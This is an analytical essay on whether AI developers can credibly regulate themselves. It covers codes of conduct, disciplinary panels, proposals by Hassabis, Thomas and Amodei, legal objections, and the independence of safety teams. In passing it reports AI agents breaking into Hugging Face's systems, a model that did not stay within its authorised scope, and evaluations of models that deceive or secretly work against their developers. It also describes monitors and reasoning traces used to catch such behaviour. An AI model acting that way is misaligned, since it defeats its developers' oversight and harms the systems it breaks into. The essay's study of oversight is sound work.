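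Between 1 and 4, each evaluator does what she expects the other to do. They may both refuse or both sign, and neither has a reason to switch alone. A panel's reputation matters a great deal in this range. If the lead thinks the panel protects its friends, she will expect the other evaluator to sign, so she will sign too. Outside members and published rulings might persuade her that he faces the same risk.

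The expected sanction also depends on how often the panel catches breaches. If it catches one in four, the actual penalty has to be above 16, or more than four times the value of the job, before both evaluators are sure to refuse. Expulsion from a computing society is a far smaller penalty than that. Losing a licence might be enough, since the lead would lose every later job in the field as well as this one.

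The result is very different if the code binds the lead but not the other evaluator, because he will sign whether or not she does. A sanction above 4 makes her refuse, but the company then dismisses her and releases the model after two weeks of testing anyway, with his signature on the form instead of hers.

This is why Strümke and colleagues want a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. National associations would keep registers of developers and update a common code, and a developer who broke it could lose the licence. An employer would then know that any replacement had the same duty to refuse. They model the proposal on medicine, but acknowledge that medical codes do not fully protect doctors who refuse and that codes for AI might achieve less than they hope. They do not settle who counts as an AI developer, and they assume that the replacement is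 a person. A company that could hand much of its testing to its own models would have less need for a replacement evaluator, unless the code required a licensed human to sign off.

Companies face a similar game if "refuse" means testing for six weeks and "sign" means releasing after two. Strümke and colleagues would start with the workers, because a company cannot choose the early release if nobody will do the unsafe work. Thomas starts with the companies. If a company spends more on safety, it releases later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing power. His examples are Anthropic, which dropped a safety pledge and cited its competitors, and OpenAI, which cut its testing time before release. He would make membership compulsory, and his suggested rules include a minimum testing period.

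Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has reached a similar conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he thinks one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

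His own company's behaviour fits the model fairly well. Amodei wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to help build the next one, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. But Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, with no rule to hold its rivals back, so a company can evidently sometimes act alone. A voluntary code would probably leave gaps anyway, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

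The collective-action argument supports any rule that binds everyone, whoever writes it, so a statute would work just as well in the table. The case for letting developers write the code has to rest on their knowledge and their willingness to comply, and the case for adding outsiders has to rest on colleagues' bias when they judge each other.

### Reich's code of responsible conduct

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, thinks AI researchers lack the professional norms that penalize bad work in other fields. In a 2022 interview with the university's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, *Rob Reich*), he compares AI research to a "late-stage teenager" that has only just noticed its own powers.

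Reich's model is how biomedical researchers handled the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, helped bring researchers and their professional societies together, and they adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher later used CRISPR on embryos, organizers of professional meetings disinvited him and journals refused his articles. The Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich says that almost nobody can name an AI scientist whose peers cast them out over a model they built. He suspects that somebody who built a system to predict criminality from faces would lose no professional opportunities.

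In the game, this kind of ostracism needs no panel, and for a scientist it could be much worse than a letter of admonishment. But the moratorium did not prevent the experiment, and a state imposed the harshest penalty.

Reich thinks one company's code achieves little, because the bad practice continues elsewhere. He wants prominent AI scientists to argue publicly for a common code. He also wants auditing agencies and civil society groups to hold companies to account, and something like the review boards that approve research on human subjects. Stanford has tried a version of such a board. Researchers applying for grants from its AI institute must pass a review by a panel that includes people from anthropology, history, medicine and philosophy. The panel reviews projects before they are funded, so it has no breaches to punish, but it does let people from other fields judge AI work.

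### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposes that the United States create a standards body like FINRA, under federal oversight. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind when he published the proposal in July 2026, and is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that independents would hold a majority and would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Industry and government would also have seats. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

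The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". At first, companies would volunteer those models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would begin by consulting the companies on the tests, then develop its own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before release in the American market. If the danger seemed serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

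In the sign-off case, this body might well have caught the problem, though 30 days is too short to repeat a six-week test plan. But it would have assessed only the model and would not have examined the lead's signature or the manager's schedule. Hassabis lists some good conduct that the body would encourage in companies, such as vetting key staff and giving safety research enough resources, but he does not describe a panel to hear complaints about companies that ignore the list.

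He also does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become mandatory, or by when. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise path to a mandatory system, along with independent audits. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said more bluntly that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," according to TechCentral. The voluntary stage corresponds to a sanction of zero in the game.

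The best defence of a voluntary first stage at arm's length from government is political. Kahn thinks that starting this way may give the plan its best chance of winning President Trump's approval. The heads of several technology companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, welcomed the plan. OpenAI confirmed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that it was working on SAFA, which would lack the federal oversight that Hassabis proposed.

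### Thomas's self-regulatory organisation

Thomas gives much more detail about who would hold power. Congress would require every company with a model above a certain size to join his SRO. The supervising agency would control that threshold, because member companies would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the SRO, so that it would depend less on any one developer than a body that companies fund directly would.

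Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. In his April article Thomas gave each company a seat, but by July he wanted the companies to elect a smaller group. This would make it harder for one company to push through rules that favoured it. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas thinks this matters because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

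A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor, who would need the votes of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the choice. Thomas wants independents whom the whole industry respects, and a company might find it harder to dismiss a ruling from people its representatives had accepted. But industry could also keep out people it fears. On a board with FINRA's numbers, five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate whom all twelve independents wanted.

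Enforcement staff would work separately from the technical staff who design the tests. They would audit companies from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and their audits would include models that a company uses only internally. They might therefore find the lead's original test plan without waiting for a junior tester to complain. (Thomas also suggests licences for the safety officers who sign evaluations.)

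If a company disputed a finding, the SRO would first try to settle the case and fix the problem. It would issue a formal ruling only in the rare disputes it couldn't settle, and the company could appeal that ruling to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court. The agency could also punish companies directly, or sanction the SRO for failing to enforce its rules.

The first appeal would go to a board that the companies partly elect, although industry governors would be in a minority and the supervisor could overrule them. Thomas leaves open who would make the original ruling.

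### Seats for people who are not experts

Both designs fill their outside seats mainly with experts. Hassabis favours prize winners, while Thomas wants governors with political judgement and some appetite for confrontation, though he still considers fluency in AI essential. The only role for civil society groups in Thomas's plan is on a committee that might choose the first independent governors. TechCentral points out that no African government would have a voice in Hassabis's body, although that body would help decide which models reached African markets.

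Some of the reasons for having outside judges also support including people from outside the field. Even an independent expert may have trained with the people who wrote the test plan. Judging whether the manager had a decent excuse doesn't take technical expertise, and a retired magistrate may have spent years answering similar questions.

A community representative would speak for people whose stakes the payoff table leaves out. The 2 that each evaluator gets from a properly tested model is only their own small share of the benefit. A hospital that lost its records in a cyberattack would have far more at stake, and its representative could describe the harm to the panel before the panel set a sanction. Strümke and colleagues argue that everyone an AI system affects should help to decide what counts as ethical, and that developers now have to be judge and jury. Hassabis similarly thinks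 that AI's wider economic and philosophical questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he does not apply the idea to his board.

Lay and community members would need help to read the test logs, and whoever explained the logs could influence their votes. A panel could limit that influence by having its independent experts give their technical opinion openly and letting the accused challenge it before all the members vote on whether there was a breach. In Thomas's design, such a panel would fit most naturally at the first formal ruling, before any appeal reaches the board.

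## The case that outside panel members cannot rescue a self-written code

A lay member who hears the safety lead's case can decide what the lead knew and whether her excuse was reasonable, but not how long a cyber test ought to last, because the companies settled that when they wrote the code. Several objections to the arrangement start from this limit. Others concern who picked the outsiders, whom they represent, and whether American law would let them punish anybody. The critics are a varied group that includes the head of a smaller AI company, who accuses the big companies of forming a cartel, and the head of one of those big companies.

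### Rules that acquit

If the code had required at least ten working days of cyber testing, an honest panel would have to acquit the manager who cut the plan from six weeks to two, because the lead still had exactly ten working days. Nine retired magistrates would reach the same verdict as nine AI executives. If they convicted the manager anyway, they would be inventing a rule after the event, and the manager would have strong grounds for appeal.

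*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives a fuller account of why rules for AI tend to be weak. By then, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Mittelstadt argues that words like "fairness" and "dignity" have several conflicting meanings, which people can hold rationally and in good faith. Developers can therefore agree on a word and still each interpret it as they see fit. He adds that a company gives up nothing by signing a code without clear, enforceable duties, but that signing can immediately improve its reputation and give politicians a reason not to legislate.

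Mittelstadt's own description of medicine suggests precedent as an answer. He writes that doctors on the ward seldom reason from broad principles and rely more on hospital policies and earlier cases. He wants AI developers to build up precedents from real systems in the same way. A panel that publishes its reasons could supply some of these precedents. If the code required "adequate" testing time, and the panel ruled that two weeks was not adequate for a six-week plan, other developers would know roughly what the word meant.

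So outsiders can have a good deal of power under a vague rule, but almost none under a precise but feeble one (ten working days). Companies that disliked a ruling could replace the vague rule with the feeble one at their next general meeting. Adding outsiders to the panel doesn't prevent this, because the companies still write the code, but adding them to the drafting committee might. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends something close to that. AI executives had offered the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards, and Brookings would accept if government and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable.

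### No licence to lose

Mittelstadt argues more broadly that AI development lacks most of what makes discipline work in medicine. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and the law and professional codes turn that shared aim into a fiduciary duty, a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, since the company that buys a hiring tool and the applicant it rejects want different things, and the developer's main legal duty is to its shareholders. If asked whose interests she was bound to protect when she signed the form, the safety lead would have several possible answers and no authority to choose between them.

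Doctors have also had longer to work out what good conduct is. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and the profession rewrote its ethics after its worst failures, with the Nuremberg Code of 1947 following Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Belmont Report of 1978 following abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Medicine has tested ways of putting principles into daily practice, while methods for building values into software had mostly stayed in universities. A negligent doctor can also be sued for malpractice and lose the right to practise, whereas an expelled programmer can keep working.

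Mittelstadt also argues that investigators can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to one person, which is a particular problem for a panel because it needs a defendant. Large teams build these systems, and the people who made a design choice may never see its effects. The sign-off case is easier than most because the form has a name on it. Mittelstadt warns too that codes for professionals draw attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical organisations. A code that binds the lead but not her employer has more or less that effect.

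Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the 2019 comparison and concluded that software developers in many countries, including Brazil, still had no licence to lose. They asked who could be held to ethical standards if the profession had no legal existence. For individual developers, that question is still open in 2026.

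Companies now face much more law. Europe can fine them, and Illinois requires audits. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals for regulation, California and New York law also requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results. The field has had some alarming failures, which may eventually change its norms as failures changed medicine's. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, an official review made 18 recommendations, Piper Alderman reports. One is that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI systems that misbehave. But governments have led that response, whereas a profession that disciplines itself would have to write such rules unprompted.

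Supporters of a code can reply that medicine is the wrong comparison. British drug companies lack doctors' shared duty to a patient, yet their code still binds them as firms. That is fair, although those companies also answer to a statutory medicines regulator if their own system fails. Mittelstadt, like Strümke and colleagues, would rather create the missing profession by licensing developers, and he would start with high-risk systems such as police facial recognition. Either way, the remedy lies in the consequences of a breach, and it makes little difference whether the panel has two outsiders or ten. Because AI development lacks settled norms, developers who write a code also have less accumulated practice to write down than doctors do.

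### Rules that burden rivals

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks the large American developers would write rules to suit themselves. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but describes the big companies' plans for setting them as a cartel.

Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the SEC designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, and it never published criteria by which a fourth could qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later, by his account, there were still three firms, and they went on to give top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. The second precedent is the exemption from competition law that European carmakers sought in 1985. They argued that modern cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers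 needed control over who could sell and service them.

The rating firms are a good warning about SAFA's plan to certify auditors and the auditors that companies will hire under the White House accord. They are a weaker comparison for a conduct code, because they graded other people's bonds and did not write rules for their own competitors. A government agency created the barrier that protected them from competition, so the example should also worry supporters of a government backstop. The carmakers are a closer comparison, because they used a safety argument to control who could compete for repairs.

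A rule can hurt rivals without mentioning them. Suppose the code requires tests that cost $20 million for each model. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $40 billion and 10 per cent for one earning $200 million. A size threshold helps, such as the one in Anthropic's proposed law, which would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the tests would take 4 per cent, which is bearable but still 80 times the large developer's share.

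Outside panel members could stop the big companies from prosecuting a small rival while excusing one another. They could do nothing about the $20 million, so the cartel charge is mostly about who writes the code.

Gomez has an interest here, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. His alternative is also less clear than his complaint. He told an investment summit that solutions will come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). But large companies can shape a statute too. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, makes the cartel charge against the government regulation that Amodei wants. It argues that the cost would fall hardest on new companies, and it questions whether the evaluators he favours are independent of Anthropic.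 If that is right, having the government write the rules would not solve the problem.

The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, offers a more useful standard. It argues that cooperation between competitors can help customers, and that regulators should ask whether a particular agreement restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. A rule against signing an evaluation you know is incomplete does none of these things and costs a start-up almost nothing, whereas a compulsory $20 million test might exclude some rivals. Gomez's objection is therefore strong against some parts of a code, but it would largely not apply to a code that only required honesty about testing.

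### Outsiders whom the industry picked

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions about a dangerous technology in private meetings, without political accountability. She cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favour a pause in AI development and data-centre building to allow for safeguards. In another poll, 86 per cent would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. She argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA would have no such overseer. She thinks any legitimate arrangement must at least be representative, transparent and accountable.

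Austin writes about the governance of AI as a whole, so applying her argument to a disciplinary panel takes a further step. Suppose the companies fill two seats with a retired magistrate and a school administrator. Both may be honest, but the public did not choose them, cannot dismiss them, and may never learn whom the companies passed over. The administrator might speak well for schools but not know what hospitals need. The companies could still point to both as proof that they had listened to the public.

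One answer is that a panel member can judge fairly whether a manager cut a test without representing anybody. Few people would want a judge to poll the public before giving a verdict. The 86 per cent in Austin's poll have a view about how much delay safety is worth, and that view belongs in the rule on testing time. On this reading, her objection, like the cartel charge, is strongest against letting the industry write the code.

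The objection does have some force against the panel's membership, though, because whoever appoints the members can avoid people who might be troublesome. A fairly simple remedy is to let a public body appoint the independent members of an AI code's panel. That would go further than the ABPI, which only has to consult a regulator about its independent members. The companies would then have to accept outsiders they would not have picked, and whether they would still join is unclear.

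### An agency that can block a model

Amodei thinks a public agency should decide whether a dangerous model reaches the market. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He would base AI regulation on agencies like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Models would go through technical testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of one that threatened public safety.

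Anthropic's framework adds penalties that would be tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research. Developers would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Anthropic also wants safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, and would let policymakers begin with a lighter version of the framework.

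OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that proposal could not block a deployment. Even a brave and independent outsider in that job would be unable to stop one.

The sign-off case illustrates the argument for giving this power to the state. An agency that ran the dropped tests itself might have stopped the model before release, while a panel would first hear of the problem eight months later. Federal law would also still bind a company that resigned from its trade association on the morning of a launch. A decision to block or release a model affects millions of people who never agreed to any industry's code.

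Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The technology investor David Sacks instead called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. In posts quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he argued that models would wait in line for approval and that America would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. He may well be right about the delays if Congress gives the agency too few people who can interpret test results.

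Like Australia, with its planned regulator, California is moving towards public control. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state has unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies.

Amodei's objection is more about the panel's powers than about who writes the code or sits on the panel, and it still leaves the panel a role. An agency decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Once it has blocked the model, it has little need to find out who shortened the tests or why the lead signed. Under Anthropic's framework, companies would still write their own safety frameworks, so the worry about weak rules would remain. An agency could set a minimum for those frameworks and leave a panel to judge the people who broke them.

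### Private panels with public power

In the evaluators' game, a sanction was sure to work only if it outweighed the value of a job, and a private society cannot impose one that large. If Congress made membership compulsory, expulsion could put a company out of business, but the panel would then face limits under the US Constitution.

The Cato Institute explains in an essay on FINRA that Congress generally cannot give a private body coercive power and leave it unsupervised. Under this limit, called the private nondelegation doctrine, courts have allowed private bodies to help with regulation when they remain subordinate to public officials who have the final word. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The body that Congress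 created to regulate horseracing has faced similar lawsuits.

Supervision solves the legal problem but weakens the case for having a private body. Under the 1934 law on securities exchanges, the SEC was supposed to stay in the background. Its chairman William O. Douglas compared its power to a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975, Congress responded to gaps in self-regulation by making more rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review. Each layer of review adds procedures and delay, but speed was one of the main arguments for letting the industry write the rules.

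Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which has argued the same point in a court case about FINRA. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how federal officers are appointed, usually through nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. Morgan says FINRA's officials enforce federal law without having been appointed that way. FINRA still operates, so AI companies needn't treat his argument as settled law. But it is an odd objection to a panel's membership, because it makes the members' independence legally irrelevant. Under it, a retired magistrate chosen by a careful nominating committee would be no better placed than an industry lobbyist.

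Cato's answer is to have private bodies develop standards, test models and carry out audits. Separate bodies would handle cyber and biological risks, each under an agency that already has expertise in the field. A federal agency would either keep the power to compel evidence, impose sanctions and suspend models, or promptly review such decisions before they took effect. In the sign-off case, a mixed panel could find that the company had broken the rule on testing time and recommend a penalty, and the agency would decide. Cato suggests that Congress set deadlines for this review and specify in advance whether a model may stay on the market during an appeal.

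A purely voluntary code avoids most of these difficulties, since a society that expels a member isn't using public power, but it does so by having sanctions that hardly matter.

### Antitrust law and the dentists

Even a voluntary code can raise problems under competition law. When competitors agree to test every model for six weeks, they also agree not to release it sooner. An article in Lawfare argues that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The White House accord endorses regular meetings between the companies to set standards. Austin calls this a "soft antitrust waiver", but adds that the administration could still threaten to prosecute any coordination it disliked.

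The Supreme Court's decision in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) shows that a panel's make-up can matter legally. North Carolina's dental board had eight members: six practising dentists, a hygienist and one consumer. When non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent them dozens of letters ordering them to stop. The FTC treated this as an attempt to shut out competition. The board replied that federal antitrust law did not apply to it because it was a state agency.

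The Court ruled for the FTC. A board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates has immunity only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be a participant in the market itself. Supervision that the state could exercise but does not is not enough.

The ruling would apply most directly to an AI body that an American state set up. A private body such as SAFA cannot claim state immunity, and would need an exemption from Congress or a good argument that its rules help competition. The code would remain an agreement between competitors no matter who sits on the panel, and prosecutors could challenge its terms.

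But the ruling suggests that a token outsider achieves very little, since the dental board had a consumer member and that made no difference to the result. A panel with an outsider majority would have a better claim that the industry did not control it. The drug companies' appeal panel, with nine outsiders and eight industry members, would barely pass a simple-majority test, and the Court did not say how many insiders amount to control.

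## Two views of what outside enforcement does to internal safety teams

Even a fair panel on firm legal ground would change the working lives of a developer's safety lead and her colleagues, possibly for the worse. On the *protective view*, a duty imposed from outside the company makes it easier for her to refuse her manager. On the *threatening view*, the same duty makes her afraid of being held responsible for what she signs and makes it easier for her manager to blame her.

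People on both sides want safety teams to be independent, so it helps to split independence into parts that a reader can check:

- the team's budget, in staff and computing power, and who can cut it
- its reporting line, meaning who can overrule the team's leader or hold up her promotion
- its access to models, including unfinished ones and the records of how they behaved in training
- its power to delay a release
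- its members' freedom to report concerns outside the company
- their protection from dismissal if they do

A team can have some of these without the others. The lead in the sign-off case could test the model, and the company needed her signature, but her manager controlled the schedule.

### Budgets and reporting lines

Budgets are the hardest part to check, because developers seldom publish what their safety teams cost. One of the few figures comes from Anthropic's deal with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An investment of $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, or under half a per cent of the $47 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic had reached by May 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding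 Its AI Risk Team* (2026). This may not be Anthropic's whole safety budget, and an outsider can't tell from it whether the people who test models could afford six weeks of cyber tests.

Reporting lines are easier to follow, at least at OpenAI, where reorganisations and departures have had a lot of press coverage. (Less coverage of other companies doesn't mean that their teams are safer.) In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on how people could control models more capable than themselves. Shortly before, Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had written that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI then put a co-founder, John Schulman, in charge of safety work, but he soon left for Anthropic. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, which means making models do what people intend, and that OpenAI's leaders had been keen to invest in it. 24tv.ua's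 *OpenAI продовжує трясти* noted that nobody knew who would replace him.

A similar dispute followed in 2026. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both describe senior people responsible for separate risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, argued that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

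That could matter when the cyber owner and the biology owner each have a small doubt about the same model. Jain is now presumably the person who has to consider those doubts together. She may do it well, but an executive who wanted to launch would only have to persuade her.

Experienced people have also left. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic quit within about a week in February 2026 and warned about the risks. By August, OpenAI had also lost its ethics chief, its chief futurist and a safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, while preparing to go public. People leave jobs for many reasons, and Schulman said he did not leave for lack of support. Still, a new head of safety who arrives a few months before a launch has little time to learn which tests matter.

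### What the team can see and what it can stop

Something close to the sign-off case seems to have happened at OpenAI. In July 2026 a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. OpenAI later said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, so the two employees appear to have been right. They could see the problem and raise it with executives, but they could not delay anything.

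A team can also lose access for technical reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's researchers used this written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who both later joined OpenAI, argued in a paper they led that developers should preserve this way of seeing how models make decisions. By the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Even with complete access to such a model, a safety team would see less than it does today.

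The best evidence that safety tests can stop a launch is OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to shelve the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the House Democrats want the pause to continue until there is independent oversight.

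Internal test results can evidently change a company's plans, but that is weaker evidence that the people who run the tests have any power of their own. Executives who had spent the summer explaining break-ins had plenty of other reasons to be careful. A better test of the staff's power would be whether a bad result changed the company's plans in a month without break-ins, when a competitor was about to launch.

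### Speaking to outsiders

Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers included terms restricting what departing staff could say about the company. OpenAI then dropped these terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). The company also said it had never taken back vested shares from people who refused to sign.

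Resigning can be a way to raise safety concerns publicly. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The following week Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, similarly warned that time to avoid disaster might be running out, according to Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*.

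Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) notes that Coxon did research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He was not on a safety team, so the reaction of a colleague who stayed is better evidence about safety staff. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. That suggests real freedom to speak at Anthropic, though it is easier to publicly discuss risks to humanity than details such as the test schedule of an unreleased model.

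The argument at OpenAI has been about private conversations with outsiders. Around the start of October 2026 the company fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes the firings. While OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its latest model, its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had switched on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then Redwood's chief scientist. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

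OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it added that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and didn't say which messages it meant. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, which she could still do because nobody had removed her old access. OpenAI has since said the access itself was not the problem.

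OpenAI has not published its evidence, so it would be rash to say who is right. It had a similar case earlier, in 2024, when it fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Superalignment, says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

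Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the firings may have frightened others. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, though he is not a neutral witness. The three fired researchers wrote in a letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, regards those rules as a key early test of whether the company wants to undo the damage. A code could include such rules, and a panel could then use them to distinguish a leak from an authorised conversation.

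### Embedded evaluators

METR's investigation is also the best example of outsiders and a safety team working together. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to make this kind of work routine through *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The plan goes further than OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), in which outside assessments mostly check the company's claims about a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. An embedded evaluator could, in principle, also find out who had shortened the tests.

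Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, although some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR's staff office space, computers and internal tools. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR, except in a few categories such as model design. Korbak and his colleagues wanted roughly this kind of written rule from OpenAI.

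OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but thinks they fall far short of an employee's access:

| Assessor | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
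| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
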